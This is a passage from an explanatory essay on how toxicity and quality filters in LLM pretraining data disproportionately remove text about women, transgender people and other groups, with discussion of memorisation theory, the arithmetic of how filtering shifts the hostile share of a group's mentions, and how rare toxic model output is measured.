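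The experiment used five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. The researchers identified the people named in each sample and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. An average sample contained 128,000 mentions of people, of which 21% referred to women. "Post-colonial" in the table is the paper's term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

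| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist (mostly sexual words) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms from Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
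| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

*Share of mentions removed, averaged over five samples.*

The five filters that look for harmful text all removed mentions of women at the highest rate, although the difference is negligible for Perspective API. C4's blocklist was nearly twice as likely to remove a mention of a Western woman as one of a Western man. Pornography accounts for part of this difference. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people in the mentions flagged by the five filters. The men's occupations were much the same as in the full samples. Among Western women, the most frequent occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common before filtering. "Model" rose in the same way among post-colonial women.

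The lists also match a good deal of text by accident. The most common matches with C4's blocklist included "dick", which is also a man's name, so the filter may have removed some mentions of men. The most common matches with the Hatebase list included "slave" and "married to". The percentages probably understate how much was removed from C4, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence containing a listed word, while C4's filter removed the whole page.

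The classifiers often flagged different sentences. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity-check flagged 2,155, but Profanity-check also flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier had flagged. A developer's choice of classifier therefore affects which kinds of text are removed.

### Quality filters and the reversal for men

The two quality filters removed far more text than the others, and they removed text about men at a higher rate than text about women. Stranisci and Hardmeier reject the explanation that text about men is more often hostile and that the filters were catching the hostility, and their figures support them. The OpenWebText-style filter kept 69.3% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged but only 55% of all sentences, so harm detection does not explain why it removed more text about men.

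The OpenWebText-style quality filter leaves much less text about women but improves the balance between women and men, while C4's blocklist leaves almost all of the text and makes the balance very slightly worse. In an average sample, the quality filter removed about 9,100 mentions of women and the blocklist about 1,100. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, 24.7% after the quality filter and 21.2% after the blocklist. Removal rates alone can't show which filter is better for women, because that depends on whether a model needs a certain amount of text about a group or a certain proportion.

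Stranisci and Hardmeier do not explain why men lose more text. Other audits suggest that quality filters score text mainly by topic and style. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that did not.

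The newspapers' average scores also rose with the wealth, education and urbanity of the area around the school, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. All the school and neighbourhood variables together explained 14% of the variation between newspapers, so a newspaper's score is only a weak indicator of its students' wealth.

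The filter gave articles from reliable and unreliable news sites much the same scores, so it was not measuring reliability either. It also rated Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry below fan fiction.

Such audits are scarce because web pages rarely say who wrote them. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. They tested ten filters on these sites, some for quality and some for identifying English. Dropping the tenth of pages that a GPT-3-style filter scored lowest removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and about 23% of estate agents' pages. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. All the quality classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

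Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, with their professional editors, to do better than individuals, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages, even within a topic. A country's wealth made no significant difference, but location did affect the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian pages repeated their content in another language. Lucy and colleagues deliberately left out race and gender, which people seldom state on such pages, so their study can't show whether quality filters disadvantage the groups that toxicity filters over-flag.

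*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) includes 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang, mostly from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles. Dolma's toxicity classifier wrongly flagged 7.8% of these sentences, and a version of HateBERT trained to recognise implicit hate wrongly flagged 31.2%. However, on a separate set of 790 sentences, half of them harmful, Dolma's classifier found only 29% of the harmful ones, while HateBERT found 80%.

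Veloso and colleagues then asked which of Dolma's filters might leave a model unfamiliar with the slang. For each term with at least ten examples, they compared the filters' scores with how well a small model trained on Dolma predicted the sentences, measured in bits per byte (as with perplexity, lower is better). Toxicity scores had no significant correlation with bits per byte. Quality scores had a negative one, so the model tended to be worse at predicting slang that the quality filter rated lower. (They reverse this at one point in their explanation, writing that filtering out low-quality examples leads to lower bits per byte, which would be an improvement.) They conclude that quality filters may be more to blame than toxicity filters.

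The result is suggestive at best, because a quality filter gives higher scores to text that resembles standard prose, which is also easier for a model to predict. Unusual slang could therefore score low and be predicted poorly even if the filter had removed none of it. To find out whether the filter contributes to the poor predictions, someone would have to train one model with the filter and one without. Still, the finding fits the table above, in which the quality filters removed many times more text than the toxicity classifiers.

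### Filtering the corpus and filtering the chatbot

Developers who filter the corpus often also put a guardrail on the finished chatbot. If both over-flag the same groups, the model learns little about them and then has trouble mentioning them. Stranisci and colleagues tested for this overlap by running the four filters and three guardrails described earlier on Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin.

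| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

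*Share of sentences flagged, by the group mentioned.*

Four of the seven systems, C4's blocklist and the three guardrails, flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The other three, which look for hate or general toxicity, showed little difference, though the Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions less often because it contains few words about transgender people. The over-flagging seems to have more to do with sexual content than with hate. Two of the guardrails agreed fairly well with the blocklist, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.5.

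The gap for transgender mentions is hard to interpret because the rates come, according to Stranisci and colleagues, from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. This selection explains why the figures are so high. The same blocklist removed only about 2 to 4% of mentions in the unselected text that Stranisci and Hardmeier used. The selection can also create a gap even if the blocklist treats both groups alike. Suppose that the blocklist flags 5% of all sentences about cisgender people and 5% of all sentences about transgender people, and that the other three filters flag a further 5% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. Among the flagged sentences, the blocklist then accounts for 50% in the first group and 77% in the second, which is almost exactly the gap in the table. The guardrails could show a similar gap because they react to the same sexual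 vocabulary.

The published rates don't quite match that description, either. If every sentence had set off at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. The finding about women is better supported, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found the same pattern in text that no filter had selected.

C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central America or its people, Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. For Western Europe, Llama Guard's rate was 6.5%. Stranisci and colleagues treat the Central American result as the largest bias in their audit, but it may well be an artefact. Their paper does not give the number of Central American sentences, but there must be at least about 400, because the Hatebase list flagged 0.2% of them and one sentence in a smaller group would be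 a larger share. A tiny sample therefore doesn't explain the high rates, but repetition could. If most of the sentences came from a few pornographic sites that label their videos or advertisements by nationality, nearly all of them would contain a sexual word, and the rates would not show how the systems treat a news report from Honduras. The paper lists neither the words that triggered the flags nor the number of websites involved, so the result shouldn't count as evidence of bias against Central Americans until someone has checked both.

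The two annotators, both linguistics students, would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues asked them what harm might follow from keeping or deleting each of the 500 sentences. The students mostly wanted to keep sentences because they contained practical information (76 sentences), expressed a political view (54) or represented a group (37). Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The students wanted to remove only 14 sentences as hate speech or discrimination. They more often objected to advertisements that treated sex workers as goods (41) or encouraged drug use and other risks (35).

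Those percentages are too high for filters in general, because the sample favoured disputed sentences, which are the most likely to be mistakes. The two students gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both mostly chose to keep the text. Corrected for this, their agreement was 0.46, which is moderate. They also treated similar sentences differently. One advertisement for escorts is among the texts to remove, as an example of objectification, while another is among the texts to keep, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Two people with other backgrounds might have judged the sentences differently, though only a very different pair would have brought the 88.5% below half.

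### The case for deleting pages anyway

A developer can accept most of these findings and still choose to filter. In audits that count mentions, a page attacking transgender people and a page by a transgender person count as equal losses, so some of the text recorded as lost is pornography or abuse of the group. Stranisci and Hardmeier concede that removing particular kinds of harmful text is not necessarily bad, even when it makes mentions of a group rarer in the corpus. Toxic language mainly targets minorities, as Sap and colleagues note, so minorities also stand to gain the most if filtering makes a model less hostile.

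More text about a group is not always better for that group. Veloso and colleagues compared small models trained on 25 different corpora and found that the models that predicted queer slang well tended to score worse on a test for prejudice against queer people. The correlation between prejudice and bits per byte was weak (−0.34) and not statistically significant, but they offer the plausible explanation that a corpus with more text about queer people may also contain more stereotypes about them, often written by outsiders. Some authors may not want their pages in a training corpus, as Lucy and colleagues point out, and those authors lose nothing when a filter removes their pages.

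The argument against filtering is that it harms the people it should protect. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on filtered text to work poorly for minority users, who would then benefit less from tools such as translation and search. Meta left toxic text in the pretraining corpus for Llama 2 in 2023, partly to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups and partly to make the model more useful for recognising hate speech. It told developers to add safety training before releasing products. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta also detected toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it, and used the information at a later stage.

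Besides deleting or keeping hateful pages, developers can publish how often their filters flag each group, as Stranisci and colleagues recommend, which would at least make the losses visible. They can also add text that the filters tend to remove. The developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, held events at which language communities helped choose websites for the corpus. Veloso and colleagues tried something similar on a very small scale, by briefly training an existing one-billion-parameter model on about 2,700 of their harmless slang sentences. Its prediction error on queer slang it had not seen fell from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte, and its prejudice score fell for every group tested.

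## What theory says about learning from rare examples

Deleting a rare page changes a model only if the model would have learned something from it. Learning theory gives two reasons to think that a model trained on billions of pages may learn from rare ones as well as picking up broad patterns. First, under fairly natural assumptions, the most accurate learner has to memorise even examples that it sees only once. Second, a language model predicts each word from the words before it, so a few hundred hostile sentences can largely determine its predictions after the name of a small group, even if they are a negligible part of the corpus.

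### Why an accurate learner memorises oddities

Neural networks often reproduce the labels of 95 to 100% of their training examples, including outliers and mislabeled examples, but get only 50 to 80% of new examples right. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that fitting the seemingly useless outliers and mislabeled examples can be necessary for the highest accuracy on new data.

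His setting is classification, in which a learning algorithm receives examples with labels, such as photographs marked "bird" or "plane", and has to label new ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. "Bird" includes close-ups of robins, distant gulls in flight and a great many other sorts of picture. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare.
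2. The learner can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen at least one example from it.
3. In a sample of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once.
4. Some of these have a true frequency of about 1/n. They will make up about 1/n of future examples too, so memorising the label of the single example improves accuracy by about that much. Others are so rare that they will probably never turn up again, and memorising them gains nothing.
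5. With only one example to go on, the learner can't tell which case it is in. It can get the benefit of the useful examples only by memorising the useless ones as well.

Feldman illustrates the last step with a simplified distribution. Half of all examples come from subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1/n, and half from subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1/n². In a sample of n = 50,000 examples, about 9,200 of the more common subpopulations and about 25,000 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once. Only the 9,200 examples from the more common subpopulations are worth memorising, but a learner can't tell from the sample which ones they are.

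Feldman defines memorisation as the difference that an example's presence makes to the learner's answer on that same example:

memorisation of example i = P(correct label for i, after training with i) − P(correct label for i, after training without i)

If a network labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when the photograph was in its training set and 20% of the time when it was not, the photograph's score is 0.75. A typical photograph scores close to 0 because the network would have labelled it correctly even without training on it.

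His main theorem gives the cost of failing to fit the single examples:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

The errors and the number are averages over possible samples, and τ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If α stands for the frequency of a subpopulation, its chance of appearing exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average of α weighted by that chance:

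τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman works this out for a sample of 50,000 drawn from 50,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Items that appear once make up about 17% of the sample, and τ is 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest item. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of the items that appear once gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible learner has an error of about 15%, all on items missing from the sample.

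Whether a learner needs to memorise a subpopulation's only training example depends on how frequent the rare subpopulations are. If every subpopulation is either common or vanishingly rare, with none near a frequency of 1/n (where n is the number of training examples), the learner can ignore these single examples with almost no loss of accuracy. When the label on a single example is more likely to be right than any other label, the best strategy is to memorise it, even though some labels memorised this way will be wrong.

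The theory also predicts which groups lose more accuracy when something limits memorisation. Model compression, which shrinks a trained model, can limit it, as can differential privacy, a training method that prevents any one example from affecting the model much. Feldman considers two groups of 5,000 subpopulations each, one supplying 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. Capping the memorisation score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller. Feldman cites experiments by other researchers that found such unequal losses with both techniques.

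### A test on photographs

If Feldman is right, memorised examples should be useful, and classifying some new examples correctly should depend on having trained on one particular example. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested both predictions on collections of labelled images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Leaving out each image in turn would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each photograph, they compared the networks that had trained on it with the rest.

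About 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. As a group, the memorised photographs, including the mislabelled ones, were therefore somewhat more useful than a random selection. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test photographs, 2.9% of the total, for which a memorised training photograph raised the chance of a correct label by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, only one training photograph had this effect.

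The dependence was even clearer in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images, accuracy on the test images that depended on them fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy. Some of these training-test pairs came from sloppy data collection, since the strongest links were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the links were weaker, and most of these joined similar-looking images from different sources. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety, had only 35 such pairs, as one would expect if memorisation matters mainly when the data has a long tail of rare examples.

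*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) objects that research on memorisation tends to lump together unusual but valid examples and plain errors. Techniques that suppress the errors may also suppress unusual examples that a model needs to treat small groups fairly. Feldman's learner cannot tell errors from valid examples because it has only the sample. A developer who filters a corpus has outside information, such as a toxicity classifier or a word list. How much that helps depends on how often the filter is wrong about the group in question.

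### From labels to generated text

Feldman's theorem concerns classification, so it applies to text generation only by analogy. Predicting the next token is a kind of classification, with tens of thousands of possible labels, but the proof assumes that a subpopulation shares one correct label, and many different words can properly follow "The Roma are". The scale also differs, because a frequency of 1/n in a pool of 9.7 billion documents, like the one behind Olmo 3, means a single document. Even a small minority will usually have far more pages than that, so the theorem applies at most to particular kinds of text within those pages, such as a dialect joke that only one forum member wrote down.

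Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) later proved a similar theorem for a simplified version of next-symbol prediction in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* In this setting, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must store nearly everything about many of the examples that appear once, including details that are useless for the task. The proof assumes that subpopulations are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language.

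Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured the effect in real but small language models. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models on random quarters of the documents. They then compared how accurately models predicted a document's tokens with and without having trained on it. For a notice in capital letters about employers' discrimination against Jews, training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. For near-identical pages about stock options, the gain was 4 points. The notice's gain was probably so large because of its capitals, since the other documents with the largest gains included tables and pages that mixed languages. A hateful post in ordinary English may not stand out in this way. The models also went through their data 60 times, whereas developers of large models repeat most pages only a few times,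 if at all.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a theorem about generated text. It considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model with well-calibrated probabilities should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses a classic statistical result that the share of a sample that appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The same holds in Feldman's example, where 17% of the sample appears once and the next item has a 17% chance of being new.

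This proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so restating it with "hostile" in place of "false" would require a corpus with no hostile pages. If the corpus does contain hostile pages, no elaborate theorem is needed, because a model that imitates the corpus well will produce hostile text about as often as it appears there.

### The hostile share of a group's mentions

Pretraining, as Kalai and colleagues put it, fits a model to the distribution of its training text. The same reasoning applies to the text that follows a particular name. Suppose that a share h of a group's mentions are hostile, and that the model gives a probability q to a hostile continuation after the group's name. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually comes next, which is

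loss(q) = −h ln q − (1 − h) ln(1 − q)

The derivative, −h/q + (1 − h)/(1 − q), is zero when q equals h. A model that fits its corpus perfectly therefore follows the name with hostile text exactly as often as the corpus does. More mentions multiply the whole loss by a constant, which doesn't move the minimum.

The figures below are invented. They compare a large group that people mostly discuss without hostility with a small group that attracts a lot of hostility.

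| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in the corpus | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Hostile mentions | 10,000 | 300 |
| Chance of hostility after the name | 1% | 30% |
| The same chance after 200 more hostile mentions | 1.02% | 42% |

About 97% of the hostile mentions concern the large group, yet hostility is 30 times as likely after the small group's name. Deleting every hostile mention of the large group would cut the corpus's total number of hostile mentions by 97% but leave the small group's rate at 30%. In the last row, 200 additional hostile posts, which one forum could easily supply, hardly change the large group's rate but raise the small group's by 12 percentage points.

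Real models depart from this ideal in at least two ways. They predict from everything that precedes a word, so a polite paragraph lowers the chance of hostility after any name. They also generalise between similar names, particularly when they have few examples. If a model in effect combined the small group's 1,000 mentions with 1,000 mentions of similar names, of which 1% were hostile, the chance of hostility after the small group's name would fall from 30% to 15.5%. Generalising could also raise that chance, if the names the model treats as similar belong to groups that people attack even more.

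Evidence from real corpora broadly supports the idea that proportions matter. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models with public training data, on pairs of sentences such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. They estimated how much more often words such as "Italy" and "lazy" occur together in each model's corpus than chance would predict. This is a relative measure, like h, and they also controlled for how common the words are. The models tended to favour a stereotype when their corpus did. The correlation appeared within the first 2,000 training steps and largely survived post-training. However, a model that prefers a stereotype won't necessarily write abuse, and a correlation doesn't establish that the word pairs caused the preference.

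*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for political opinions. The study scored the training text on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. This score had a correlation of 0.88 with the positions that the models took, although only about 5% of pretraining documents were politically engaged. Eight issues is a small sample, and because the corpora took similar positions on them, the study can't show what would happen if the balance of supporting and opposing documents changed.

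Soetan (2026) found a contrary result in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, which examined a small, older model that other researchers had trained on hospital notes. Of 32 statistically significant differences between patient groups in the model's predictions, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the notes. For example, "refused" appeared twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man.

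Soetan concludes that the model mostly generates its own bias instead of inheriting it. The comparison is a weak test of the argument about shares, though, because it sorts the notes by the patient's recorded race. A model learns from the text of the notes, and a note about a Black patient may not contain the word "Black". The model was also built from BERT, which had already learned associations from general text. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of significant findings, which it elsewhere gives as 17.

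### What a filter does to that share

A filter changes h by removing hostile and harmless mentions at different rates. Let r and f again stand for the fractions of hostile and harmless text that it removes, this time counting only mentions of one group. Out of M mentions, hM(1 − r) hostile ones and (1 − h)M(1 − f) harmless ones remain, so the new hostile share is

h′ = h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f))

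The effect is easier to see in odds. The filter multiplies the odds of hostility, h/(1 − h), by (1 − r)/(1 − f). The share falls if r is greater than f and rises if f is greater than r, whatever it was at the start. With the invented small group from above, and equally invented filters, the results are:

| Hostile mentions caught (r) | Harmless mentions removed (f) | Mentions left out of 1,000 | Hostile share afterwards |
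|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 590 | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 430 | 35% |

The filter in the last row makes the model more hostile towards the group, even though it deletes half of the hostile text.

Over-flagging raises the hostile share of the remaining text only if the filter removes a larger fraction of the harmless sentences (f) than of the harmful ones (r). At the rates that Veloso and colleagues measured for queer slang, their version of HateBERT would reduce a hostile share of 30% to 11%. Dolma's classifier, which missed most of the harmful sentences, would reduce it only to 25%. These figures are rough because the rates for harmless and harmful sentences come from different test sets. The share is most likely to rise under a blocklist that contains a reclaimed slur, if members of the group use the word a lot and most of the people attacking them avoid it. Finding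 out whether this happens would require measuring r and f together for a blocklist and a particular group in a web corpus, which nobody seems to have done.

Quality filters could also shift the share in either direction, since they don't select for hostility. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without a filter that kept the best-scoring tenth of documents. On one test of stereotypes, the filter raised the score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Among smaller models that differed only in their random starting point, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the fall may be noise.

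Even the filter in the first row of the table, which works well by ordinary standards, removes 140 harmless mentions of the small group. This leaves the model with less text about the group's food, festivals or history, and learning this kind of knowledge does depend on the absolute number of mentions.

### How many mentions a fact needs

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that earlier language models answered factual questions more accurately when the relevant facts appeared more often in their training data. For each of thousands of quiz questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents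 and over 55% when there were 10,000.

People who could look at the relevant page did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that rare questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had had few. The counts of relevant documents are approximate, since only about 60% of the documents they checked by hand contained useful information. Larger models did better on rare questions, but by extrapolation a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer them well from memory. Letting the model look up documents was far more promising.

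Current models are much better, but the pattern persists. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test made of questions about things that don't exist, treats it as well established that models invent more about concepts that are rarer in their training text.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of training-data frequency inside models. A language model represents each word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, a single linear formula (the country's vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a fixed vector) closely approximates the model's whole computation from question to answer. To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit the vector for one subject, such as a country, and checked whether the model then gave the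 answer for a different subject.

The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers of a relation appeared together in training, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the answers alone. Success averaged above 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in training for a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for one with 6 billion, and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion. It made no difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training. Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size. The threshold is also an average for a relation, so a model may well know an individual fact from fewer mentions. Still, a group with 1,000 mentions in total will have far fewer for any particular fact about it.

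### Why hostility may not behave like a fact

Merullo and colleagues deliberately left out associations that aren't facts. They note that models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Hostility towards a group is also one of these looser associations, and it probably differs from factual knowledge in two ways that affect what filtering can achieve.

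The total number of times a group is mentioned in training data predicts whether a model knows facts about the group, such as its main festival, but not whether the model insults it. Pages that mention a fact mostly agree on it, so each additional page helps the model learn it. But pages about a group contradict one another in how they portray it, so a thousand more friendly mentions would have the opposite effect on the model's output from a thousand more hostile ones, although both would presumably help the model learn facts about the group.

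A model can also apply hostility to groups that it has rarely or never seen attacked. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) draws on an earlier distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them, and systematic facts, which follow from a rule. The date of a festival is arbitrary, while "They should go back where they came from" is much closer to a rule because it can be said about any group. A model that has seen it used against ten groups needs very little further data to produce it about an eleventh. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that even memorised rare examples can contribute to such new combinations.

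If so, deleting every hostile mention of a small group may not prevent hostile output about it, because the model can still learn the phrasing from attacks on other groups. Harmless pages about the group that the filter deletes by mistake are harder to replace, because few other pages contain the same facts.

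## Measuring rare toxic output

Researchers have to test what models write to learn whether deleting hostile pages from the training data makes a model less hostile, because they can't work it out from theory. Toxic output is hard to measure because it is rare and nobody can read millions of replies, so software does most of the scoring. A test can miss an insult if it samples too few replies or leaves out the group being insulted, or if the classifier doesn't recognise the insult.

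### RealToxicityPrompts

RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, has long been the standard test for base models. They took 100,000 English sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic, while the other 77,000 count as non-toxic. The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores every continuation.

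Two figures summarise the result:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both describe a model's worst output rather than its typical output. If one continuation of a prompt scores 0.8 and the other 24 score 0.1, their average is only 0.13. Expected maximum toxicity still uses the 0.8 for that prompt, and toxicity probability counts the prompt as a failure.

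| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web style | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

The last column shows the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. For GPT-3, this was half of the prompts, which does not mean that half of its continuations were toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), GPT-2 continued each non-toxic prompt once, and 4.2% of the continuations scored 0.5 or more. If every prompt carried that same risk, 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation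 in 25 attempts. The 48% in the table suggests that the risk is concentrated in some of the prompts, but the comparison is rough because the replication used only part of the dataset and a later version of Perspective API.

Many of the "non-toxic" prompts are also the openings of toxic sentences. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 22,000 of the prompts did, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must come from toxic sentences. A model that has learned how such sentences usually end will complete them with toxic text. Gehman and colleagues made half the sentences toxic because toxic text is rare and a random selection would have contained little of it, so the results don't estimate how often a model is toxic in ordinary use. With no prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 33% of its sets of 25.

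Results based on different numbers of generated texts can't be compared, because the maximum toxicity score can only stay the same or rise as more texts are generated. For GPT-2 without a prompt, the expected maximum was 0.44 with 25 texts and 0.65 with 100. Most of the five models tested exceeded 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

### How rare output escapes a test

If a model gives a toxic reply with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one toxic reply among k is

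1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a probability of 0.001 and 25 replies, this is about 2.5%. The same model would give about 1,000 toxic replies in a million.

| Probability of a toxic reply | At least one in 25 replies | At least one in 3,000 replies | Expected number in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | almost certain | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 26% | 100 |
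| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0025% | 0.3% | 1 |

A test that finds no toxic replies puts an upper limit on the rate of toxic replies but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3/n. For 3,000 replies the limit is about 0.1%, and a model just below it would still produce nearly 1,000 toxic replies in a million.

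RealToxicityPrompts has 100,000 prompts, and 25 continuations of each make 2.5 million texts. That is enough to measure a model's average over those prompts very precisely. Results are much less precise for any one prompt, or for a group that only a few prompts mention.

Toxic output rates well below one in 1,000 are realistic for current assistants. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to grade about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations involving four OpenAI models. They defined hate as abusive, demeaning or violent content about protected groups, and harassment as hostile content about anyone else.

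| Model | Hate per 100,000 replies | Harassment per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 63.4 |

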